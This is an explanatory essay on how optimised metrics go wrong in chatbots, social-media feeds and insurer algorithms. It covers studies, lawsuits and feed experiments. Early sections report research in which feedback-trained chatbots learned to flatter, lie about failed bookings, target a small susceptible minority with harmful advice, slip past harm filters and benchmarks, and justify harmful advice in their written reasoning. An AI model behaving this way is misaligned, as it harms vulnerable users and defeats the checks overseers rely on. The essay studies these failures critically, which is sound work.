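The April update flattered users in general, so everyone could notice it. Williams and colleagues studied a case that is harder to notice, in which only a few users reward harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. The same model also played the users in all four settings they tried, though in one of them OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the users' feedback. In each round, they collected conversations, then trained the chatbot towards those with positive feedback and away from those with negative feedback.

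| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as stealing or taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
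| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The original model behaved acceptably except in some of the risky-choice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

At first every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people want a therapist to tell them hard truths. The researchers therefore made only some users susceptible. These users' background notes implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while other users' notes described independent people. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes did not call the susceptible users gullible.

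A hypothetical example shows why training would teach a chatbot to treat 2% of users differently. The chatbot talks to 1,000 people, 20 of whom are susceptible. Sensible advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users but only 30% of susceptible ones. Encouragement earns a thumbs-up from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs-up from 20 susceptible users | Total |
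|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Targeting earns the most approval, and ordinary users see nothing wrong. A company that compared only the totals would count the change from 790 to 802 as a small improvement. As with teenagers on social media, the average does not show the harm to a minority, but here the system produces that harm selectively.

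Standard tests also missed the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and many scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the difference between scores before and after training disappeared. The test questions did not contain the cues that set off the harmful answers.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot in the therapy setting behaved about as badly as before. Its benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was getting smaller.

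The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, a subtler tactic that the filter was bad at spotting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

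When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning is therefore a poor warning sign, though written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer. Training on user feedback also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

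The researchers simulated all the users in these experiments and chose how they would respond. They admit that the risky-choice setting is unrealistic, because its users enjoy themselves whenever they take the harmful option. The work therefore shows that this kind of training can lead a chatbot to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but not that any company's chatbot has done so. The researchers note that a trial with real people would be costly and might be unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to persuade real reviewers that wrong answers were right.

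Paid reviewers offer some protection against targeting. A model usually has no information about the reviewer who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on reviewers in general. Users, however, tell a chatbot a great deal about themselves before they rate it, so a model trained on their ratings can learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users.

Their chatbots also did not need to plan far ahead. Most training covered only one or two exchanges. When the researchers extended it to ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Better methods for training on long conversations could make manipulation more effective. They might also reward a chatbot for changing what its users want, as some simulated feeds do.

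### How flattery affects people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) first compares 11 leading models with human advisers, then reports experiments with human participants. In the comparison, the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than the advisers did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This also harms the other person in the conflict, who never used the chatbot and cannot rate its answers.

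Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained the chatbot on these ratings would therefore have made it worse for their relationships. The experiments recorded only what people said they intended to do after a short exchange, so they cannot show how many would have refused to apologise, or whether months of flattery would have a larger effect.

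The 50% figure describes models from 2025 and should not be applied to current chatbots, because developers have since released several new generations. A better score on a newer test would suggest improvement for typical users, but the results of Williams and colleagues are a reason to check susceptible users separately. A tester could send a chatbot the same request from two invented users, one of whom seems lonely and dependent, and compare the answers. This would detect targeting only if the tester guessed which cues the model had learned to use.

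### Lawsuits over teenagers and chatbots

Megan Garcia filed one of the first of these cases in October 2024. She sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, along with its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders weeks earlier. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide seven months before the lawsuit. According to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), Garcia alleged that he had formed a deep relationship with the company's chatbots and withdrawn from his family, and that the company did not respond adequately when he mentioned harming himself.

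The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbots contributed to Sewell's death. Character.AI declined to comment. Google had earlier said that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing its model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

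Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Kentucky sued the company the day after news of the settlements, alleging that it preyed on children and led them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes this as the first such case by a state. On 12 October 2026 Character.AI said it had entered bankruptcy and would seek a buyer under court supervision, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

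Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and gave him dangerous information, and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's argument that Adam broke the terms of service, that his parents quoted selectively from his conversations, and that by his own account his suicidal thoughts began years before he used the chatbot. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The conversations are under seal, so outsiders cannot judge whether the quotations are fair.

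Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so the update cannot have affected him. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may also have been too agreeable, but the problems with that update do not prove it.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with others for joint handling. There are 13 cases according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 12 according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Some involve adults whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly reinforced. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so the joint proceeding is still at an early stage.

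More families have sued since. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his parents' account and includes no reply from OpenAI. They say he had no history of mental illness and had asked ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy that January. Over the next three months, they allege, it steered him towards bleak ideas about life and death, and OpenAI alerted nobody after he asked about ending his life. If they are right, the changes OpenAI made in 2025 did not protect him. A test for flattery might not have revealed the danger, because it would check whether a chatbot agrees with ideas the user already holds, and his parents allege that ChatGPT led him to new ones.

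Eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general also cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and dependence.

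### Whether anyone trained for engagement

The Habib family's complaint likewise describes ChatGPT as designed to maximise engagement, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). In its own account of the April update, OpenAI says it rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, which measure approval, and mentions usage patterns only as something it examines in A/B tests before a launch. On this evidence, approval was a training objective at OpenAI, while engagement was a business interest and one measure of a finished model.

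Choosing models by usage can still shape them. Suppose a company trains five versions without rewarding usage and releases the one people use most. If it does this with every update, usage will tend to rise as if the company had rewarded it. OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave usage when it decided to launch.

The chatbot's behaviour also doesn't show whether the model was trained for approval or engagement, because either could produce the same flattery. People in the 2025 experiments preferred flattering answers and were more willing to return to the model that gave them.

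Some developers have openly trained chatbots for engagement. Irvine and colleagues (2023), whose work Williams and colleagues cite, rewarded chatbots for keeping real users in conversation. Nobody has shown publicly that OpenAI or Character.AI did the same. Character.AI settled the Garcia case before a trial could examine how the company trained its models. The best evidence about OpenAI would be a list of the reward signals and their weights for each version of GPT-4o. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand it over.

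## Faulty specification or business incentive

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which suggests that the company did not want the model to flatter users. Facebook kept its heavy weight on comments for years after its own staff had warned about the effects. In both cases a measurable target led to harm, but a badly chosen measure explains the first case better than the second. To distinguish a faulty measure from a faulty incentive, one has to find where the original goal was lost.

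### Four levels at which a goal can be lost

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. An operator has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and get the system to act on it, and any of these steps can fail. Adding society above the operator gives four levels: what society wants, what the firm wants, the metric the firm adopts, and what the model learns.

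A firm's interests conflict with society's when the firm gains from something that harms other people, as when an insurer saves money by refusing needed care.

A firm's metric diverges from its goals because those goals are hard to measure quickly. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan explains that a platform may want advertising revenue and contented users, but an algorithm cannot use either goal to choose which post to show one person at one moment. It can use clicks and watch time, because every post produces some. Netflix, which sells subscriptions, has the same problem. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), it optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for whether members stay in the long term. Optimising for such proxies can work against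 the firm's own goals. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

Optimising a metric can also teach a model something its developers did not intend. In an example from Korinek and Balwit, a developer who wants to avoid racial bias removes race from the data for a CV-screening system. The system infers race from names and addresses instead and repeats the bias of past hiring. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a similarly unexpected result from a large field experiment on a platform. A campaign intended to promote social good temporarily changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from this behaviour, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended.

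| | Engagement-ranked feed | Length-of-stay limit | Approval-trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What society wants | People who are better informed and no worse off for the time they spend | Care for as long as each patient needs it, without wasted days | Honest help that is safe for vulnerable people |
| What the firm wants | Users who keep returning, and advertising revenue | Lower spending out of a fixed payment | Users who like the product and keep using it |
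| Metric (the proxy) | Predicted clicks, comments and watch time | Days of care compared with the forecast | Thumbs-up ratings and reviewers' choices |
| What the model learns | Which posts each user reacts to | How long similar patients stayed | Which answers people approve of, including flattery |
| What the proxy omits | Regret, lost sleep, mood and effects on others | Whether this patient can manage at home | Whether the advice turns out well |
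| Who bears the cost | Users, especially vulnerable teenagers, and their families | Patients, relatives and sometimes taxpayers | Susceptible users and the people around them |
| Missing correcting signal | What users think of their time later, and how they fare | What happened to patients who never appealed | A rating given after the consequences are known |

### The charge that the system works as designed

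HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, asks whether NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, is broken or "working as designed". The second possibility raises a serious objection to the idea of specification failure, because the algorithm may be pursuing the objective the company intended.

On this view, an objective is misspecified only if it differs from what the person who set it wanted. If an insurer that wants to spend less sets a target for days of care, and the days and spending both fall, the system has done what the insurer intended. Calling the result a specification failure treats an executive decision as an accident and makes it a problem for engineers. A better metric would not help, because a firm that profits from the harm has no reason to adopt one.

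Facebook provides strong evidence for this objection. In early 2021 it surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and trained models to recognise each kind. Posts that reached more people were more likely to be bad, so staff wanted to demote bad posts. The first model suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. The company could measure something its ranking formula left out, but it gave up part of the benefit to keep people opening the app. Narayanan also describes platforms' reliance on automatic, unthinking choices as "entirely intentional", since designers work to remove the pauses in which users might reconsider.

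The newsletter's own argument about insurers is weaker because its evidence comes from appeals, and nobody appeals against a stay that an insurer wrongly approved. It says that the errors run overwhelmingly towards denying necessary care, implying that honest mistakes would go both ways. But appeals would show errors in only one direction even if the insurer made just as many in the other. CVS's internal documents are better evidence of motive, since they show that the company shelved a plan to require fewer approvals to avoid losing savings.

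### How well the objection fits the cases

One reply is that a firm can get exactly what it wanted and still have the wrong objective, because society wanted something else. Korinek and Balwit would call this a failure of social alignment. The reply is correct, but anyone who makes it grants most of the objection. If society's wishes always count as the true specification, every factory that pollutes a river has a "misspecified objective", and the term tells us nothing that "externality" doesn't.

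Korinek and Balwit point out that people agree on only some choices, so they can hold a system only to a partial list of shared preferences. Nearly everyone would agree that a depressed 14-year-old should not receive a stream of posts about self-harm, but they would not agree on how much political anger is too much. Medicare already defines who qualifies for nursing home care, so an insurer that stops paying for someone who still qualifies has broken a rule. Facebook had no comparable rule in 2018 for how many points a comment should earn. The insurer's case calls for enforcing Medicare's rule, but a rule for the feed would have to be decided before anyone could enforce it.

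Another reply is that the harm often hurts the firm too, so the firm did not get what it wanted. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay on how platforms order posts, shows that this depends on the kind of harm. It says that platforms care most about whether users keep coming back, but that teams often chase short-term engagement because it is easier to measure. Clickbait, scams and misleading headlines attract clicks but typically drive people away eventually. Platforms that demote them usually keep more users, so in these cases optimising for short-term engagement works against the firm's own goal.

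The essay reports the opposite for what it calls sensitive content, such as abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. Showing less of this content often lowers retention, so a company with a perfect measure of retention would remove the clickbait but might keep much of the abuse. Yet the essay estimates that moderation often makes up around 5% of platforms' costs, even though its effect on retention is typically closer to 0.1% or less. It attributes this spending partly to a sense of moral duty and partly to pressure from advertisers, regulators and the press. It cites little public evidence on sensitive content and retention, so outsiders cannot easily check how large the conflict between retention and moderation is.

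Wrongful denials cost the insurers little as long as few patients appeal. Chatbot developers have mixed incentives. The April update embarrassed OpenAI enough that the company withdrew it, but people in the 2025 experiments were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them. A developer may therefore gain users through mild flattery, even if crude flattery would drive them away.

The remaining reply is that the people who built these systems often did not intend the harm. Lerman describes the misalignment of feeds as "functional, not intended". Kleinberg and colleagues make the strongest case for this view, because the platform in their model serves people too much of what they regret even though it has no profit motive.

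The same thought experiment shows that a faulty metric can do harm without a bad incentive in the other systems too. A charity that ended every nursing-home stay on the forecast date would still send some patients home too early, and a non-profit developer that trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would still teach it to flatter.

Correcting the measure would also leave the business incentive in place. An insurer with a perfect measure of how many days each patient needs would still save $400 for each needed day it refused. A platform with a perfect measure of retention would still gain from abuse that keeps people on the app. All three systems can have both faults, and repairing one would not repair the other. The objection therefore holds for the "bad for the world" model but not as a general account.

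Good intentions also become a weaker explanation over time. Narayanan argues that well-meaning staff may miss harm at first because companies usually rely on A/B tests and can rarely wait six months for the result. If someone slowly decides that an app has done her no good and quits, nobody can tell which of the many changes was responsible. Harm to public life is even harder to detect because it also affects the comparison group. These limits explain why staff did not see the harm, but not why a company keeps a formula after its own data scientists have described what it does.

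### Stuart Russell's claim about predictable users

In the cases above, people chose the metric and the models mostly did what it rewarded. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further, claiming that feeds learned a strategy nobody intended. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he said designers expected feeds to maximise clicks by showing people more of what they liked. Instead, as the New Statesman (2021) quotes him, the algorithms learned to raise their reward "by making the user more predictable". People with extreme views seem to be easier to predict, so on his account feeds have pushed people towards extremes. In his book *Human Compatible*, he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

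A feed can get more clicks from readers whose choices are easier to predict. Suppose two readers each click on half the articles in an even mix of left-wing and right-wing news. The first clicks on 50% of the articles from each side, so a feed that selects articles only by their politics gets 50 clicks per 100 articles whichever side it shows him. The second clicks on 90% of the articles from one side and 10% from the other, so the same feed gets 90 clicks per 100 by showing her only the side she prefers. Turning the first reader into the second would raise clicks by 80%.

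As in the example of cookery and crime posts, a system will learn to do this as a strategy only if its training rewards later clicks. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, note that recommenders have traditionally served users' current wishes, but companies increasingly train them for long-term engagement. In their simulation, a recommender that planned ahead drove users' tastes towards a single point. It scored 35% worse than a short-sighted one on their measure of unwanted shifts, though the short-sighted one moved tastes too. They wrote that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

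In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) found something closer to Russell's story. Their simulated news recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early suggestions so that they would click more reliably on later ones. They also explain why such tampering is hard to detect. Alice and Bob might click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of their behaviour are identical, and don't directly show either student's opinions or whether the system has changed them. As in the other simulations, though, the researchers chose how persuadable the users were.

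The sceptics mostly accept the mechanism but doubt that it has had much effect. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences*, argues that changing people is hard, and that any gain from it would be lost in random variation and small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing someone's taste from informing her. A recommender may profit from introducing a viewer to a channel with many follow-up videos, but she may have wanted such videos all along. A reply points out that Facebook has tested reinforcement learning for its notifications, which could at least in theory create the incentive Russell describes.

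Figures from Narayanan also count against the claim. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is a little over 5%. He concludes that people are "just not that predictable". If years of using feeds had made users predictable, one might expect higher rates, though nobody knows what they would have been otherwise.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, break the loop between feeds and users into three steps: from engagement to recommendations, from recommendations to beliefs, and from beliefs back to engagement. They found some evidence for each step, but the effects tended to be small or depend on the setting. Because studies measured each step differently, nobody had shown the complete loop. Extreme views do not always go with narrow reading.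 One study they quote found that visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to read the New York Times in the same month. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) still describes findings on how recommenders affect the variety of what people consume as "often conflicting".

Stray and colleagues add that a small average effect could hide large effects on a few people, or effects that build up over years. So Russell's mechanism is a real risk wherever a company trains a feed to plan ahead, but there is little evidence that it explains the harm feeds have done so far. A feed can harm a depressed teenager by accurately predicting what she will open, without changing her.

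### What turns on the diagnosis

When a metric works against the interests of the firm that uses it, engineers can replace it with the firm's support. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time. According to *Ranking by engagement*, clicks fell in the short term but more users stayed in the long term. YouTube had its own reasons to make the change, so no regulator had to force it.

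Such repairs can go wrong even when the company wants them. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from as high as 30 points to 1.5 but left the weight of comments high. Narayanan thinks this may have backfired, because divisive posts reliably draw comments.

When a metric serves the firm at other people's expense, a better metric will meet the same resistance as the first "bad for the world" model. Somebody then has to change what the firm gains, through liability, a different way of paying it, or regulation. The size of the change can be surprising. Suppose an insurer ends many nursing-home stays ten days too early, at $400 a day, and has to pay for those days only when a patient wins an appeal. If a share $\rho$ of all these patients win, the early endings stop being profitable only when each win costs the insurer an additional

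$$F = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \times \$4{,}000$$

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and roughly 90% of them won. At those rates $\rho$ is 0.0018, and the extra cost would have to be about $2.2 million per win. If 17% of all denied patients won, the inspector general's figure for refused admissions to nursing facilities, about $20,000 would be enough. An outside check on denials that nobody appeals could therefore do more than a very large penalty for the few that people do appeal. Whether the court lets the families sue on behalf of a whole class also matters, since that could make the company pay for people who never appealed.

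People who blame incentives still need to understand the metric. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even someone who thinks profit is most of the problem needs a model of how users behave, because a regulator has to say which practices a rule covers. A rule that only limited time on an app would treat a film a user loved the same as an hour of scrolling she regretted.

Russell would probably put much of the blame on those who make the rules. *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a brief summary on a socialist website, reports him saying it is silly to blame corporations for maximising profit because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". That argument is fair for harms the rules don't yet cover, but it is a weak defence for a company that breaks the rules or hides what it knows.

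### When the firm knows about the harm

Korinek and Balwit give two versions of a case in which a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement, and it increases political polarisation. In one, Mark is dismayed, and they call this a classic case of too narrow a goal with unexpected side effects. In the other, he finds out and does not change course, and they call it a failure of social alignment. Only Mark's response differs between the two versions.

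Polarisation remains a side effect in both versions, because the objective does not include it. Once Mark finds out, though, he can no longer claim it was an accident. Medicine uses the term in much the same way. The leaflet in a box of tablets lists side effects that the manufacturer knows about, and the list doesn't excuse a doctor who prescribes the tablets carelessly. But a patient who takes the tablets gets the benefit as well as the harm, and can refuse them. When an insurer stops paying for care too soon, it benefits at the patient's expense. If the insurer knows this and continues, "side effect" is still accurate but leaves out the most important fact, that someone decided to accept the harm on the patient's behalf.

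The right description can therefore change while the system stays the same. When Facebook introduced its new weights in January 2018, it could reasonably say it expected them to help. By November, its staff had documented some of the damage. A company needs time to check such a warning and test alternatives, but the longer it keeps the formula, the more it is choosing to accept the harm.

It is harder to settle what counts as knowledge in the UnitedHealth case. The complaint alleges that the company knew how often patients won their appeals and how rarely they appealed. Even if that is true, the company could not have worked out from the appeals how many of its other denials were wrong, but it would have had a strong reason to check a sample. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions, and the court has not ruled on the allegation.

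If firms were responsible only for harms they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for them. The school districts suing Meta allege something similar, saying that it stopped a study after unfavourable results. Meta says the study's method was flawed. A fairer standard would also cover harms a firm could have discovered at reasonable cost. For example, an insurer can review a few hundred denials that nobody appealed, and a chatbot developer can test for flattery before a launch. OpenAI could plausibly say that the scale of the problem in April 2025 surprised it, although its staff had already discussed the risk. It has since published its own account of the causes, so it could not plausibly claim surprise if a second update failed in the same way.

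## Ways to change what the system optimises

Once a company knows that its measure leaves something out, it can try to measure the missing part. For a feed, the most direct way is to ask its readers.

### Surveys and long-term retention

A platform might show a small sample of users a question beneath a post, such as whether it was worth their time. Too few people reply for the company to rank every post by their answers, so engineers train a model to predict what any user would say about any post. The prediction becomes one more term in the ranking score:

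$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{a} w_a\,P(a \mid u,i) + w_s\,P(\text{worth it} \mid u,i)$$

Here $w_s$ is the weight of the survey answer. In the earlier example with 15 points for a comment, post B scored 0.49 and post A scored 0.25. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of calling A worth her time and a 30% chance of saying so about B. Post A moves ahead only if $w_s$ is above 0.8, because the 0.30 difference in probability, multiplied by $w_s$, has to exceed the 0.24 gap in score. With a lower weight, the company could truthfully say that it uses satisfaction surveys and still show B first.

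YouTube has long used signals from user surveys, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024). Some platform employees agree with critics that feeds should aim for long-term value to users, as WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* notes. But survey answers are only a proxy for that value. People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and a depressed teenager may say a post about self-harm was worth her time. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what readers said they wanted, anger fell, but so did exposure to political opponents. The extra button in Shirali's model could collect similar information from people who never fill in surveys.

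Engineers can also choose the weights that keep the most users active months later, but small changes in retention are hard to detect. Suppose 80% of users normally remain after six months, and a new formula would raise this to 80.1%. By the usual statistical standards, a test would need about 2.5 million people in each group to detect the change reliably, so only the largest platforms could run it. Retention also doesn't distinguish users who stay because the app is good for them from those who stay because their friends are there.

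### Approval across opposed groups

Engagement ranking adds up reactions, so a post that delights one political side can score well even if the other side dislikes it. "Bridging" algorithms favour posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. One simple version predicts how much each side will approve of a post and ranks the post by the lower prediction.

| Post | Approval among Democrats | Approval among Republicans | Average | Lower of the two |
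|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| D | 30% | 25% | 27.5% | 25% |

The average puts C first, while the bridging rule puts D first by a wide margin. X and the online consultation tool Polis have used bridging algorithms, with varying success.

Someone has to choose which groups a bridging algorithm considers. One that promotes content liked by both Democrats and Republicans would still promote a video about extreme dieting if both groups enjoyed it, so bridging may reduce political hostility without helping a teenager like Molly Russell.

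### Re-ranking real feeds

The 2020 election study by Guess and colleagues tested the simplest alternative to engagement ranking, a feed with the newest posts first. From October to December, the researchers gave this feed to some of the 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in the study. They found no significant change in users' feelings about the other political side. Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, according to Princeton University (2023). The abstract of *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, although they saw less uncivil content on Facebook. A chronological feed therefore costs the company money and removes some of the ranking's benefits as well as its harms.

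A narrower change might keep more of the benefits. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested one on X without the company's help. The 1,256 American participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down for one group and added more of them for another, for a week. Each group had its own control group.

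People who saw 91% less of this material than their controls ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw 23% more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. While using the feed with less of this material, people also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on 100-point scales, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting change in emotions.

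The evidence on engagement is less settled. The 2024 preprint reported no significant difference in time spent. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version published in *Science* in 2025, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they did see, but the lost time would still matter to a company that earns money from advertising.

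Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could control the whole ranking. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment William Brady led with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly gave each person an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological one, or one that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

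The redesigned feed exposed people to less toxic content than the engagement-ranked one, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. Engagement ranking did not significantly increase posting, liking or sharing. This weakens the usual business case for it, though time on the site may matter more to advertisers than likes. Bluesky's users lean left, and the platform is much smaller than Facebook, so a similar redesign might have different effects elsewhere.

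*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the longest of these tests. It combined a competition for new ranking methods with a six-month trial that assigned 9,386 people to an unchanged feed or one of five alternatives. Each alternative changed people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds together, but only on desktop computers. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved toxic posts down. Of the other three, one added news from credible sources, one inserted posts that challenged political stereotypes, and one replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value.

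| Outcome, all five alternatives together | Change compared with the unchanged feed |
|---|---|
| Index of political polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other, out of 100 | −1.5 points |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
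| Wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other side | No significant change |

The fall in polarisation is small and only just significant. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes, and if none had changed, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result at this significance level about 40% of the time. But the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the drop is similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. A drop this small is also compatible with the null result from 2020, because that experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.03 standard deviations or more.

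Demoting toxic posts while promoting constructive ones significantly reduced polarisation, as did adding news. A feed based on cross-party approval did not significantly reduce polarisation, and it reduced the time people spent on X. Adding news also gave people worse experiences, so a change that reduces polarisation can still make the app less pleasant to use.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopts such a ranking, because friends would share different posts and creators would adapt to the new formula. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards.

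### Limits on measured harm

A company can keep its main objective and add a guardrail metric. In mathematical terms, it chooses the ranking rule $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; G(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\pi) \le h$$

where $G$ is the objective, such as time on the app, $H$ is a measured harm, such as the share of users who say they lost sleep, and $h$ is the most harm the company will accept. Engineers often solve this by maximising $G(\pi) - \lambda H(\pi)$ and raising $\lambda$ until the harm falls to the ceiling. The number $\lambda$ is then the price of harm in minutes of use. If the company fixed $\lambda$ in advance, enough extra engagement could justify any amount of harm. A ceiling rules that out.

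In practice a guardrail is usually a rule about what can launch. For example, OpenAI has promised to block models that flatter users, even when A/B tests look good. Such rules can still let small harms add up. If a feed's tests cannot detect a loss of less than 0.2 minutes of sleep a night, 50 launches could each pass and together reduce users' sleep by nearly ten minutes a night. To notice this, the company would have to leave one group's feed unchanged for a year and compare that group's sleep with everyone else's.

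A ceiling also protects only what it measures. Suppose ten units are divided among engagement, mood and sleep, and the true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The ceiling lets mood fall by at most one unit from its starting level, but it does not cover sleep.

| Rule | Engagement | Mood | Sleep | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.41 |
| Maximise engagement with no guardrail | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
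| Mood may not fall below 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.38 |
| Neither mood nor sleep may fall below 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5.46 |

The guardrail on mood alone is better than having none, but the system still cuts sleep as much as it can. With guardrails on both mood and sleep, people end up slightly better off than they began, even though the system was not given the true value.

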